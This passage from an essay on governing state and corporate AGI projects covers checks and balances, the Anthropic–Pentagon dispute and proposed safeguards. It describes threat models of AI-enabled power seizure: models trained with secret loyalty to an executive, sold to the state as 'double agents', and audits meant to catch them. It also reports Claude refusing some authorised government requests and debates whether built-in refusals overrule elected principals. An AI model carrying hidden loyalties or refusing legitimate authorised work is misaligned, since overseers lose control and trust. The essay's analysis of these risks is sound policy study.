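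Employees of private laboratories have fewer protections. Aschenbrenner's case shows how hard it can be to separate a warning from a breach of the rules. OpenAI dismissed him after he told its board that the company's security was too weak. He says the company accused him of leaking other information and that its real motive was political, while OpenAI says his concerns had nothing to do with the dismissal. Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft bill that would require large developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) mentions both a package of AI measures that includes support for whistleblowers and a separate bill from Representative Jay Obernolte.

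These proposals mostly address risks from the models. A researcher who discovered that a project's leader was training a model to obey only him would also need the right to report that. The report would have to go to someone with clearance whom neither the leader nor the president could dismiss. Members of Congress come closest to meeting that requirement, since only voters or their colleagues can remove them.

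## Company leaders and officials in one project

When a company and a government build AGI together, a researcher who wants to report the project's leader may not be sure who that is. Company leaders and officials share the decisions, whatever the project's legal form. The decisions that matter most to a political order are what the AI will refuse to do, who may give it orders, who can switch it off, and who can dismiss the people who decide those things.

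A project's legal form is a poor guide to who makes its decisions. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the Manhattan Project's main plutonium plant under a contract that paid it a profit of one dollar, but General Groves made the final decision on everything important. Conversely, if a government owned a project outright but only the engineers understood the models, officials might approve whatever the engineers proposed, much as Glennon thinks presidents approve what their security officials propose.

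### From contracts to nationalisation

| Form | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The company sets its terms, and the government chooses whether to buy | The Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic |
| Commissions for executives | Company and army decide separately, but the same people advise both | Detachment 201 |
| Voluntary accord | The companies, which promise the government certain safeguards | The White House accord of September 2026 |
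| Public stake | The managers, though the state shares the profits and may hold vetoes | Intel, US Steel |
| Shared board | Directors from both sides | Comsat, a satellite company |
| Compulsion | The government on whatever its order covers, the company on the rest | Orders under the Defense Production Act |
| Nationalisation | The government, usually through the old managers | American railways, 1917 to 1920 |

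In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army on adopting new technology, and each of them was to serve about 120 hours a year. The Army said it would keep them away from decisions that could benefit their employers. Serving so few hours gives them little control over the Army, and officers swear an oath to the Constitution, which chief executives do not. The unit matters more because it could make such close ties routine. A company whose executives are also Army officers may find it harder to refuse the Army's requests, and an official who wants a favour has a contact inside the company.

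On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several guests who did not sign, including Sankar, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon.

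The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee it all. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and no court could enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no auditor and that the text sets no common testing method. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

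Unlike a constitution, the accord does not set out who may give orders or how others can remove them, although Trump called it "almost like a constitution". Its purpose is to give the public confidence that the technology is "operating as intended", but a model secretly loyal to a chief executive would be operating as he intended. An outside auditor might still catch such a loyalty if the executive had hidden it from his own board.

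MeriTalk (2026) reports that Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force is considering making companies report incidents, and that it has 120 days from October 4 to send Trump its recommendations. Clayton cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications during testing. Such reports would help the state restrain the companies more than they would help anyone restrain the state, since Clayton answers to the president.

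The number of companies partly owned by the US government has grown quickly. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, whose analyst says the administration acquired the stakes without approval from Congress. In August 2025 Trump called for the head of the chipmaker Intel to resign, and days later he announced that the government would take a 10% stake in the company. The government's "golden share" in US Steel lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters, and the company's charter gives that veto to Trump himself while he is president.

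Trump said in June 2026 that the government might also take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, 2026). A month later the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted every leading AI company to give 5% of its shares to a public fund (as cited in Moon, 2026). A 5% stake would give the government few votes, but the government would get richer as the companies grew, so it would have a reason not to restrain them. If the fund paid dividends to citizens, voters would also have a reason to oppose restraints.

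A president can also influence a company without owning any of it, and one who can choose who runs it has more say than a 5% shareholder. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board had ruled out Jensen Huang's return and begun looking for a successor before Trump successfully lobbied for him.

Trump has also said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. If executives and officials sat on it together and could give orders about the models, it would be a shared board. The president appointed three of the fifteen directors of Comsat, which Congress created in 1962 to run communications satellites. However, Comsat's satellites relayed telephone calls, and a majority on its board could not have used them to take over the country.

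Nationalisation can be temporary. President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 and put his Treasury secretary, who was also his son-in-law, in charge of them. The government returned them to their owners in March 1920 and could no longer use the tracks and engines. A government that returned an AI company to its owners, however, could keep copies of the models.

### What each side lacks

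So far, companies control the leading AI systems and the government controls the lawful use of force. While they are separate, a company can refuse to sell its AI, refuse to train a model for some purpose, go to court or tell the public. The government can investigate the company, prosecute its leaders or send the police to its data centres. Each can therefore stop the other from seizing power, at least for a while. Officials and executives who act together give up these checks. If they plotted to seize power, they would already have both the AI and a claim to be obeyed, without needing another partner.

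In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus ranks an alliance between company leaders and officials among the most likely routes to rule by a handful of people. The company avoids a fight with its government, and the president gets people who can build his systems. The alliance can also look legal at first, because governments and companies routinely sign agreements.

Governments depend on their citizens for money as well as soldiers. In *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay he published in 2026 as head of a new OpenAI team that studies how to keep societies free, Dean Ball argues that the output of data centres could replace taxes just as automated forces could replace soldiers. A joint project between company leaders and officials would control the source of both the revenue and the military force.

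Whether a joint project adds danger depends on whether seizing power through it would take both partners or only one. Suppose that one president in ten and one chief executive in ten would seize power if they could. If a seizure requires both, and neither chose the other, the chance that both are willing is 1%. That chance rises to 10% if the president can pick the chief executive, because a willing president will find a willing chief executive. If the project gives each of them full command, so that either can act alone, the chance that at least one is willing is 19%.

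Competition among companies protects against a plot less than one would hope. If the president needs just one willing chief executive out of four, he has a 34% chance of finding one, which makes the chance of a plot 3.4%, compared with 1% if there were only one chief executive to ask. These numbers are invented, but the effect is real, because one executive's refusal protects the public only if all the others refuse too.

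### Could one company do it alone?

Cotra argues that a company might not need an ally. She reasons that people will increasingly depend on AI to protect them from AI. Developers already use it to find flaws in software before attackers do, auditors may need it to catch automated fraud, and police may need it against drones. A country's defences will then be limited by the quality of the AI that runs them.

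That is tolerable while several companies have similar systems. But if the leading company is three months ahead when AI starts doing AI research, and this makes research ten times faster, its lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The leader's AI could become so much stronger than any other that only the same AI could defend against it. Cotra gives the example that people might have to rely on Claude for protection against Claude itself.

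She thinks such a company could use its position in two ways. It could sell the state a model that is loyal to the company or its chief executive, which would in effect fill the police and army with double agents. Or it could sell nothing and use its own systems to design weapons that would threaten the US military.

The danger depends on how quickly the jump happens. If it takes two years, officials have time to notice, competitors have time to catch up, and police without any AI can arrest a chief executive or disconnect a data centre. If it takes two months and happens in secret, nobody outside the company may know there is anything to disconnect. Even then, the company would struggle to hide a private army, so the route through sales to the state is more plausible.

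Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that stop a chief executive from secretly retraining them. Outsiders would have to verify compliance with both rules. The sales rule would close the gap between the models a company has and those everyone else can buy, but it would also put the most dangerous abilities on the market. A rival with the same model and a hundredth of the computing power would still be far weaker. Cotra was less keen on a rule to keep several companies level, partly because a tighter race leaves each company less time for safety.

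### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government did try to stop each other. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the company's model Claude was soon being used on military systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. It said that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons and that mass AI surveillance would threaten Americans' privacy.

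Both limits cover activities that the law may permit. Agencies can buy Americans' location records without a warrant, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them. The dispute was about who should set limits where the law does not.

The government's concerns went beyond those two limits. PJ Media's pro-Pentagon opinion piece *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) notes that Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work. A later disagreement over a secret operation abroad made officials worry that the model might fail when they needed it.

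Talks broke down at the end of February. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* says that the label is more common for foreign adversaries and that Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive it. Contractors must now certify that they do not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* points out that the armed forces were still using Claude in the war with Iran when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic.

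Other laboratories accepted the Pentagon's terms or something close to them. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to all lawful uses a few days earlier. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Altman said the deal respected the same two principles, but the contract allowed all lawful purposes and relied heavily on existing law and policy to define the limits. After criticism, OpenAI got the Pentagon to add explicit wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Google reportedly signed a similar agreement in April. It discouraged mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

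Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. One law defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's action under that law in the spring and ruled the action unlawful in August. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them and had no real reason to expect sabotage, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

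The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate technology the government buys. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the case under that law. It refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued, and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why". They also rejected the claim that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, finding that it had excluded the company for refusing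 contract terms.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, because she thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly and that Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The ruling leaves other federal agencies free to use Claude. Four days after the ruling, Amodei stood with Trump at the White House and signed the accord.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later 17 former national security officials supported the petition. Hegseth had signed the formal determination on March 3, four days after announcing the result, and the officials argued that he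 had reached his conclusion first and looked for reasons afterwards, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports.

On November 18 the administration urged the court to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (filing summarised in Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

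### A check on the state, or a firm overruling it

Anthropic's supporters can describe its refusal as a private version of the soldier's. The Pentagon wanted to be free to do whatever the law did not forbid, in a field where the law is years behind the technology, and a company that understood the technology refused. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, calls the dispute a warning shot. If a government can blacklist any company whose safeguards it dislikes, as the former officials fear, other companies will hesitate to build safeguards. The fear extends to machines that would refuse an illegal order, because under the majority's reasoning a built-in refusal is a risk whenever it blocks a task that the Pentagon considers authorised.

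The Pentagon's supporters reply that voters elected the president, not Amodei, and that Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, so a company that adds its own rules is governing without a mandate. A commander who depends on Claude in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a legal opinion from Anthropic. Feaver's rule that civilian leaders have a right to be wrong seems to apply to contractors at least as strongly as to generals. And if Anthropic may forbid surveillance, a supplier with worse principles may forbid the government to investigate the supplier's friends.

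Any business may decline a job, and a government may hire someone else. The harder case is a company that has taken the job and still decides, through the model's training, what the model will do. The Pentagon was entitled to dislike that, but it could have quietly ended the contract and turned to OpenAI, which it hired anyway. The label's only added effect was to bar Claude from other contractors' military work. The two courts disagree about whether that was a precaution or a punishment, partly because the two laws set different tests.

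The refusal did little to check state power, because the Pentagon had a replacement supplier the same night. Such a refusal stops a government only if the company is irreplaceable, and an irreplaceable company is the kind Cotra fears. Trump's June memorandum against supplier shut-offs weakens this check further.

### When a public takeover helps

The British East India Company is history's best example of a company that became too powerful. It collected taxes, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's own, who swore loyalty to the company rather than the Crown. Investor.bg's *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bulgarian summary of a Bloomberg column by Gautam Mukunda, says the company raised taxes in Bengal during a famine that killed at least a million people. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the British government took over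 the company's territory and army.

Before then, separation had not protected people very well. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons held the company's shares or took its money. From 1784 a board of ministers supervised the company's political business, making British India a joint project for more than seventy years, and the abuses continued. The takeover strengthened the British constitution by putting the army under a minister who answered to Parliament. But Indians, who had no vote, could not remove their new ruler either.

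A government takeover can therefore end the danger from a private company, but the public is safer only if the new owner answers to more people than the old one did. In a reply to Cotra's essay, a reader who signs as Linch calls nationalisation much more likely than a company seizing power. He worries that the executive branch would then control which values go into the leading models and when companies release them. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagined something similar in one ending of its *AI 2027* scenarios. In that ending, the government partly nationalises AI, and a small committee oversees it, with the chief executive as one of several members. The group calls this concentration of power undesirable but prefers it to a chief executive in sole command.

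A government also has to take over an AI company early enough, because once it depends on that one company's AI for its own defence, it might need the company's consent. Britain could dissolve the East India Company because a rebellion had wrecked the company's army and reputation.

Amodei told CBS in September that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company, according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He would prefer some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments. He has an obvious interest in keeping his company, but the figures above suggest he is right to want approval from more than one party. He also said such an arrangement would take years to build, whereas the gap Cotra describes could open in months.

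## Whether existing constitutional checks would hold

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States already has institutions that could keep an AGI project answerable to the public. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecasts that by about 2028 the leading laboratories will merge into a government-directed project, perhaps through defence contracts rather than outright nationalisation. He calls this a prediction more than a recommendation, but he considers it the only sane option.

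Aschenbrenner argues that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years", a remark quoted in the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. He points to laws, courts, the separation of powers and officers who refuse illegal orders. The army could already seize power, he says, but it does not, and nobody thinks it should be kept in check by letting private companies own nuclear weapons. He thinks the chief executive of a company with superintelligence, by contrast, might be able to overthrow the government.

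He adds that the AI laboratories' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He probably means OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The episode supports his low opinion of company boards, and it also shows that legal authority can fail when employees refuse to go along with it.

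### What each check could do

| Check | What it could do to a state AGI project | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Replace the president who commands the project, or give Congress to his opponents | An honest count, and losers who leave |
| Congress | Refuse money, question officials and executives under oath, reject nominees, impeach | Knowledge of the project, and enough votes |
| Courts | Forbid an unlawful use and free people whom the government has wrongly detained | Someone able to sue, and officials who obey |
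| States | Run elections, refuse permits for data centres, prosecute crimes that a president cannot pardon | Facilities and people within their reach |
| Press | Tell voters, judges and legislators what the project is doing | Sources inside it |
| Officers' oath | Oblige officers to put the Constitution above the president | Officers whose help the president needs |

The strongest point in favour of these checks is that a president would have to get past all of them. Suppose he wanted the project to spy on the opposing party, and each of the six checks had a 50% chance of stopping him. If they worked independently, his chance of success would be 1 in 64, or under 2%. But if there were also a 30% chance that the project's secrecy disabled all six together, his chance would rise to about 31%. The number of checks therefore matters less than whether a single failure could disable them all.

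Aschenbrenner's comparison with private control is also less favourable to the state than it looks. Companies have to obey courts, answer subpoenas and submit to police searches. A president commands the federal police, which is one reason nonplus estimates that heads of government pose more of the danger than company leaders. Aschenbrenner asks how the checks and balances on the project would work and says hardly anyone has tried to find out.

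### The atomic monopoly

The best precedent for the view that the checks would hold is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. President Truman's party lost both houses of Congress in 1946, and he accepted the result. That year Congress rejected a bill that would have let serving officers run the atomic programme, after many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it. Congress instead created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five civilian members whom the Senate had to confirm. When the armed forces asked for custody of the bombs in 1948, Truman refused. In 1952, when the country had hundreds of bombs, he obeyed the Supreme Court and gave back the steel mills he had seized.

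The years before 1945 are less encouraging. Truman chaired a Senate committee on waste in war production, and in 1943 the secretary of war asked him not to look into a mysterious plant in Washington state. He agreed, and learned what the plant was for only when he became president, after almost three months as vice president. Officials had told seven congressional leaders about the bomb in 1944 because the project needed more money, and they hid the spending in the army's budget. Aschenbrenner says the country should not repeat this and suggests that the Senate confirm the AGI project's key officials.

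Secrecy also damaged a check that Aschenbrenner would like to copy. He suggests an alliance of democracies like the one in the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone without each other's consent. Congress did not know about the agreement when it passed a law in 1946 that stopped the United States from sharing atomic information with any country, including Britain. The law's sponsor later said he would have written it differently if he had known. Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948.

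The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the atomic bomb permanently enlarged the power of the presidency. Because the bomb might have to be used within minutes, the president alone could decide to use it. Protecting it required secret budgets, security clearances and new intelligence agencies, and presidents became used to acting without Congress. Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without asking for a declaration of war, and Congress has not declared war since 1942.

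Wills probably attributes too much to the bomb. The presidency was already gaining power under Franklin Roosevelt, and a long conflict with the Soviet Union would have led to spying and secrecy anyway. British prime ministers have had nuclear weapons since the 1950s and still lose office quickly when their own party turns against them. But Wills identifies a kind of damage that Truman's good behaviour does not rule out, in which a country keeps its elections but its legislature loses much of its control over war.

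The precedent's most important weakness is that a bomb cannot govern, spy on people or police them, so Truman needed as many officials and soldiers as any other president. Bomb material was also easier to keep in one place than an AI model, which is a file that someone can copy. The 1946 law made the government the owner of nearly all the bomb material. Aschenbrenner notes that companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. By that standard, he says, the AGI project he expects would be unusually private.

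*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which also favours a national effort, is less confident than Aschenbrenner. It says that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this" and calls for something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. But the American nuclear chain of command lets the president order a launch without anyone's agreement, and only stops those below him from launching without his order. Applied to AGI, it would guard against a rogue engineer or general but would not restrain the most powerful insider.

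### Rulers who needed people

Dean Ball's essay on "parchment barriers", which OpenAI published in August 2026 as the author's own view, makes the pessimistic case. The phrase comes from James Madison, who doubted in 1788 that written limits alone would hold back people seeking power. Ball argues that such limits worked because rulers depended on soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, any of whom could withhold their help. He quotes the philosopher David Hume's observation that governors have only opinion to support them. If machines supplied the force, revenue and administration, people could keep voting and still have no real influence.

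Ball says that the founders wanted to set ambitious people against one another, and he thinks a new balance is possible. He would accept some concentration of power as long as no small group could dominate the rest. He does not say who should hold which powers, and his team has only begun to work on that question.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about states in more detail. They think that elections receive too much of the credit for keeping governments responsive, and that the need for citizens' work, taxes and military service may matter more. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, had to educate their people to compete economically, and on this account that helped to make them democracies two generations later. AI would weaken the need for citizens in three places:

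- Tax revenue would come increasingly from AI profits instead of citizens' work.
- Automated security forces would not refuse orders, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they began.
- AI systems might draft, interpret and apply the law, until few citizens could understand it well enough to use it against the state.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between countries to be one of the pressures pushing governments towards this, since a state that kept people in these jobs might fall behind. Ball worries about a small group dominating everyone else, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think politicians could lose control too, as they come to rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

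Both arguments depend on the idea that governments give people rights because they need those people. The evidence for this is mixed. Like Forethought, Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, countries that live on oil money, as a warning. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the governments spend much of their oil money on citizens, though citizens still cannot vote them out. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. A 2011 study by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them more authoritarian.

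The American South is a harder case for both sides. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, after the state adopted a new constitution designed to exclude them. The Fifteenth Amendment had forbidden this since 1870, so the checks that Aschenbrenner says held for two centuries failed millions of people for most of a century. The South's economy also depended heavily on Black workers, but that did not protect their right to vote. They regained it in 1965, when a mass movement persuaded the federal government to enforce the law. Dependence on people gives them bargaining power, but they also need a way to organise and somebody willing to act on their behalf.

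### Elections and the 2026 midterms

The latest test of American elections went well. On November 3, 2026, the Democrats won both houses of Congress from President Trump's party, with at least 54 of 100 senators and probably more than 250 of 435 representatives, according to National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026). Trump, who has falsely called American elections corrupt, told the New York Times that night that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results.

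Many local officials had feared interference in the 2026 midterms. The Justice Department sent monitors to every state, and earlier in the year the FBI had seized materials from the 2020 election. NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026) reported no widespread disruption, although officials in New Mexico heard that monitors had been questioning voters. Sending federal observers has been routine since the Voting Rights Act. ODIHR (2026), the election office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, regretted that Washington had not invited it to observe. The White House answered that Americans can oversee their own elections, according to Heilprin's *White House defends excluding OSCE observers at U.S. midterms* (2026).

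Pew Research Center's *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (2026) found that 83% of voters thought officials had run the elections well nationwide, including 97% of those who voted for Democratic House candidates and 63% of those who voted for Republicans. Voters on the losing side usually express less confidence in an election.

These results are good evidence that a president with a large security apparatus can still lose an election. They are weaker evidence about AGI, partly because Trump was not on the ballot and kept his office. To test whether elections can check a state AGI project, a vote would have to remove the person who commands it.

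In 2020 Trump lost the presidential election and tried to overturn the result. He asked Georgia's secretary of state to "find" 11,780 votes, in a call he has always defended as proper, and he pressed Vice President Mike Pence to reject some states' electoral votes. Both men were Republicans, and both refused. The result stood because the count depended on people who could refuse, and thousands of local offices still run American elections. Automating the army would not directly change who runs elections, but it might change what happens if a president ignores the count.

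Speed weakens elections more than it weakens any other check, because their dates are fixed. Aschenbrenner expects automated research to produce ten years of AI progress in one year, and he expects this intelligence explosion to be under way in 2028 or 2029. At that rate, the outgoing president would command the project through about two years' worth of progress in the 74 days between the 2028 election and the inauguration on January 20, 2029, after voters had chosen someone else. Secrecy adds to the problem, since voters could judge only the parts of the project they had heard about.

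### Congress

The midterms will give Trump's Democratic opponents a House majority and, from January 3, 2027, control of its committees, which can issue subpoenas. In August 2026 House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions about its models, but only the Republican Speaker could have brought about sworn testimony from the heads of AI companies, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, are keeping a list of what Democrats have promised to investigate, which includes AI companies, surveillance, chip exports and the industry's ties to the White House.

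A subpoena does little against an administration that refuses to comply. The House held three attorneys general in contempt between 2012 and 2024, one each under Obama, Trump and Biden, and the Justice Department prosecuted none of them. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, who did not hold government office when they ignored subpoenas about the January 6, 2021, attack, both went to prison. National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* therefore expects investigators to turn to companies and private citizens if the administration resists. In an AGI project run jointly by the government and a company, the company's leaders would be easier to compel to testify than officials, but they could make themselves harder to question by leaving the most sensitive decisions to those officials.

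Changing the law is even slower. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will need some Republican support, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) concludes that many AI proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. Removing a president also takes two-thirds of the senators present, and the Senate has never removed one. In the Associated Press report *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, published by WPXI, Nat Purser, who works on AI auditing policy, says that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

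Control of funding is Congress's best check on an AGI project, because either house can refuse to approve more money. This works best when the project needs new funding every year. In July 2025 Congress gave the armed forces about $150 billion that they can spend until September 2029, and a project with multiyear funding like this could outlast a hostile majority. During the government shutdown that October, the administration paid soldiers with about $8 billion meant for military research. Objecting was awkward because members of both parties wanted the soldiers paid. An AGI project that earned revenue by selling its services might not need Congress's money.

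Congress can overcome secrecy if it chooses to. The 1946 law that created the Atomic Energy Commission also set up a joint committee of both houses and required the commission to keep it informed. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) proposes a joint committee on AI, mainly because of the danger of automated AI research. Such a committee would entitle a few dozen members of Congress, including opponents of the president, to regular information about a state project.

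### Courts

Courts have stopped this administration several times, most prominently over Trump's emergency tariffs, which he dropped once the Supreme Court ruled against them in February 2026. That ruling came a little more than a year after he imposed the first tariffs. At Aschenbrenner's rate, AI would make about ten years' worth of progress in that time. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon took nearly seven months to reach an appeals court ruling and was still unresolved in late November. Judges can act faster by issuing temporary orders, but in 2025 the Supreme Court suspended many of the lower courts' orders against the administration while the cases continued.

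Courts also rely on the executive to enforce their decisions, since the marshals who carry out federal court orders belong to the Justice Department. In July 2025 The Washington Post reviewed about 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the Trump administration and found accusations of defiance or evasion in roughly a third. The administration denied defying the courts, and many of the disputes were about delay or the meaning of an order. Presidents still rarely refuse openly to obey a court, probably because they would have to persuade many subordinates to risk punishment with them.

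Secrecy can keep courts from checking the government. In 1948 an American bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the air force withhold its accident report to protect military secrets, without reading the report itself. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and said little about the equipment. Even if judges did read the records of an AGI project, they might not understand them without help from the people who ran it.

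Automation would weaken the threat of criminal punishment as a check on the president. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts, reasoning that a president who feared prison might be too cautious. Directing a state AGI project would probably count as official in most respects. The president's subordinates can still go to prison, although he can pardon them for federal crimes. If machines did most of their work, few people would be left for that threat to deter.

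### States, the press and the oath

States have influence over the project mostly because it needs land, water and electricity. *Big Tech CEOs Could Soon Be Forced to Testify Under Oath* (Barrientos, 2026) cites USA Today figures showing that more than 30 ballot measures about data centres appeared in 13 states in November 2026, and nearly all passed. But states generally cannot regulate the federal government's own operations, and it owns plenty of land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium. A state would have more power over a private company building on private land than over a government project at Oak Ridge.

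Besides the freedom to publish, the press needs sources and the willingness to print what it learns. The New York Times knew before the 2004 presidential election that the NSA was wiretapping Americans without warrants. It held the story for more than a year, partly because the Bush administration said publication would help terrorists, and printed it in December 2005, after Bush had won re-election. Officials in a race to AGI could make a similar appeal more forcefully, since they could say that a few weeks' delay might decide the outcome. Reporters would also have fewer potential sources if AI systems did most of the work.

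American officers swear an oath to the Constitution that does not mention obeying the president. In an AGI project, the oath would bind only the officers assigned to it, and it would restrain a president only while he needed them. Aschenbrenner makes much the same point about companies in a footnote, where he says that a chief executive could carry out a coup without his employees' cooperation because AI would by then have replaced most of them. A president whose officers had been replaced would be in the same position, yet Aschenbrenner counts generals who refuse illegal orders among the safeguards that make a government project the better choice.

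## Safeguards that could be added to a state project

Someone who accepts that elections, courts and Congress would struggle to restrain a state AGI project can still favour racing if the state adds new checks as it goes. Two works go furthest in describing possible checks. Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups recommends measures for both companies and governments. Hastings-Woodhouse designs a single project under the direct control of the US government. She focuses mainly on accidents and leaves the concentration of power outside her paper's scope, but she wants the project to have a plan for responding to an "internal coup". The plan might involve emergency shutdowns or the army.

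| Safeguard | Whom it mainly restrains | Who enforces it | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules for legitimate use | The president and officials | Companies, through training and contracts, or Congress | Low, unless the AI refuses too much |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Project leaders and engineers | Independent auditors | A delay before each new model comes into use |
| Access shared among branches and parties | Anyone who would otherwise have the best AI alone | Congress | Little delay, but more people who could leak |
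| Logs open to overseers | Everyone who instructs the AI | Overseers outside the project | Low |
| Several suppliers for critical systems | Project leaders | The armed forces, as the buyer | Duplicated work |
| Authority to pause | Project leaders | Staff and a board | High |

### Rules for legitimate use

Forethought would write the rules into contracts between companies and the government, and into model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI should behave and that developers train it to follow. For example, government AI should not serve a political party's interests, and nobody should command enough military AI to stage a coup alone. Orders would have to pass through several officers, or several senior officials would have to approve them, perhaps with a judge able to veto. Some rules would have to go further than the law, since giving a model a secret loyalty may not be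 a crime.

In April 2025 Forethought considered contracts an especially promising safeguard, partly because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. But a government can switch suppliers. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic the following year, OpenAI agreed within hours to supply the Pentagon. Contract terms therefore restrain a president only if every capable supplier insists on them or Congress makes them law. If the state owned the only project, there would be no independent supplier to insist on them.

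### Audits for hidden loyalties

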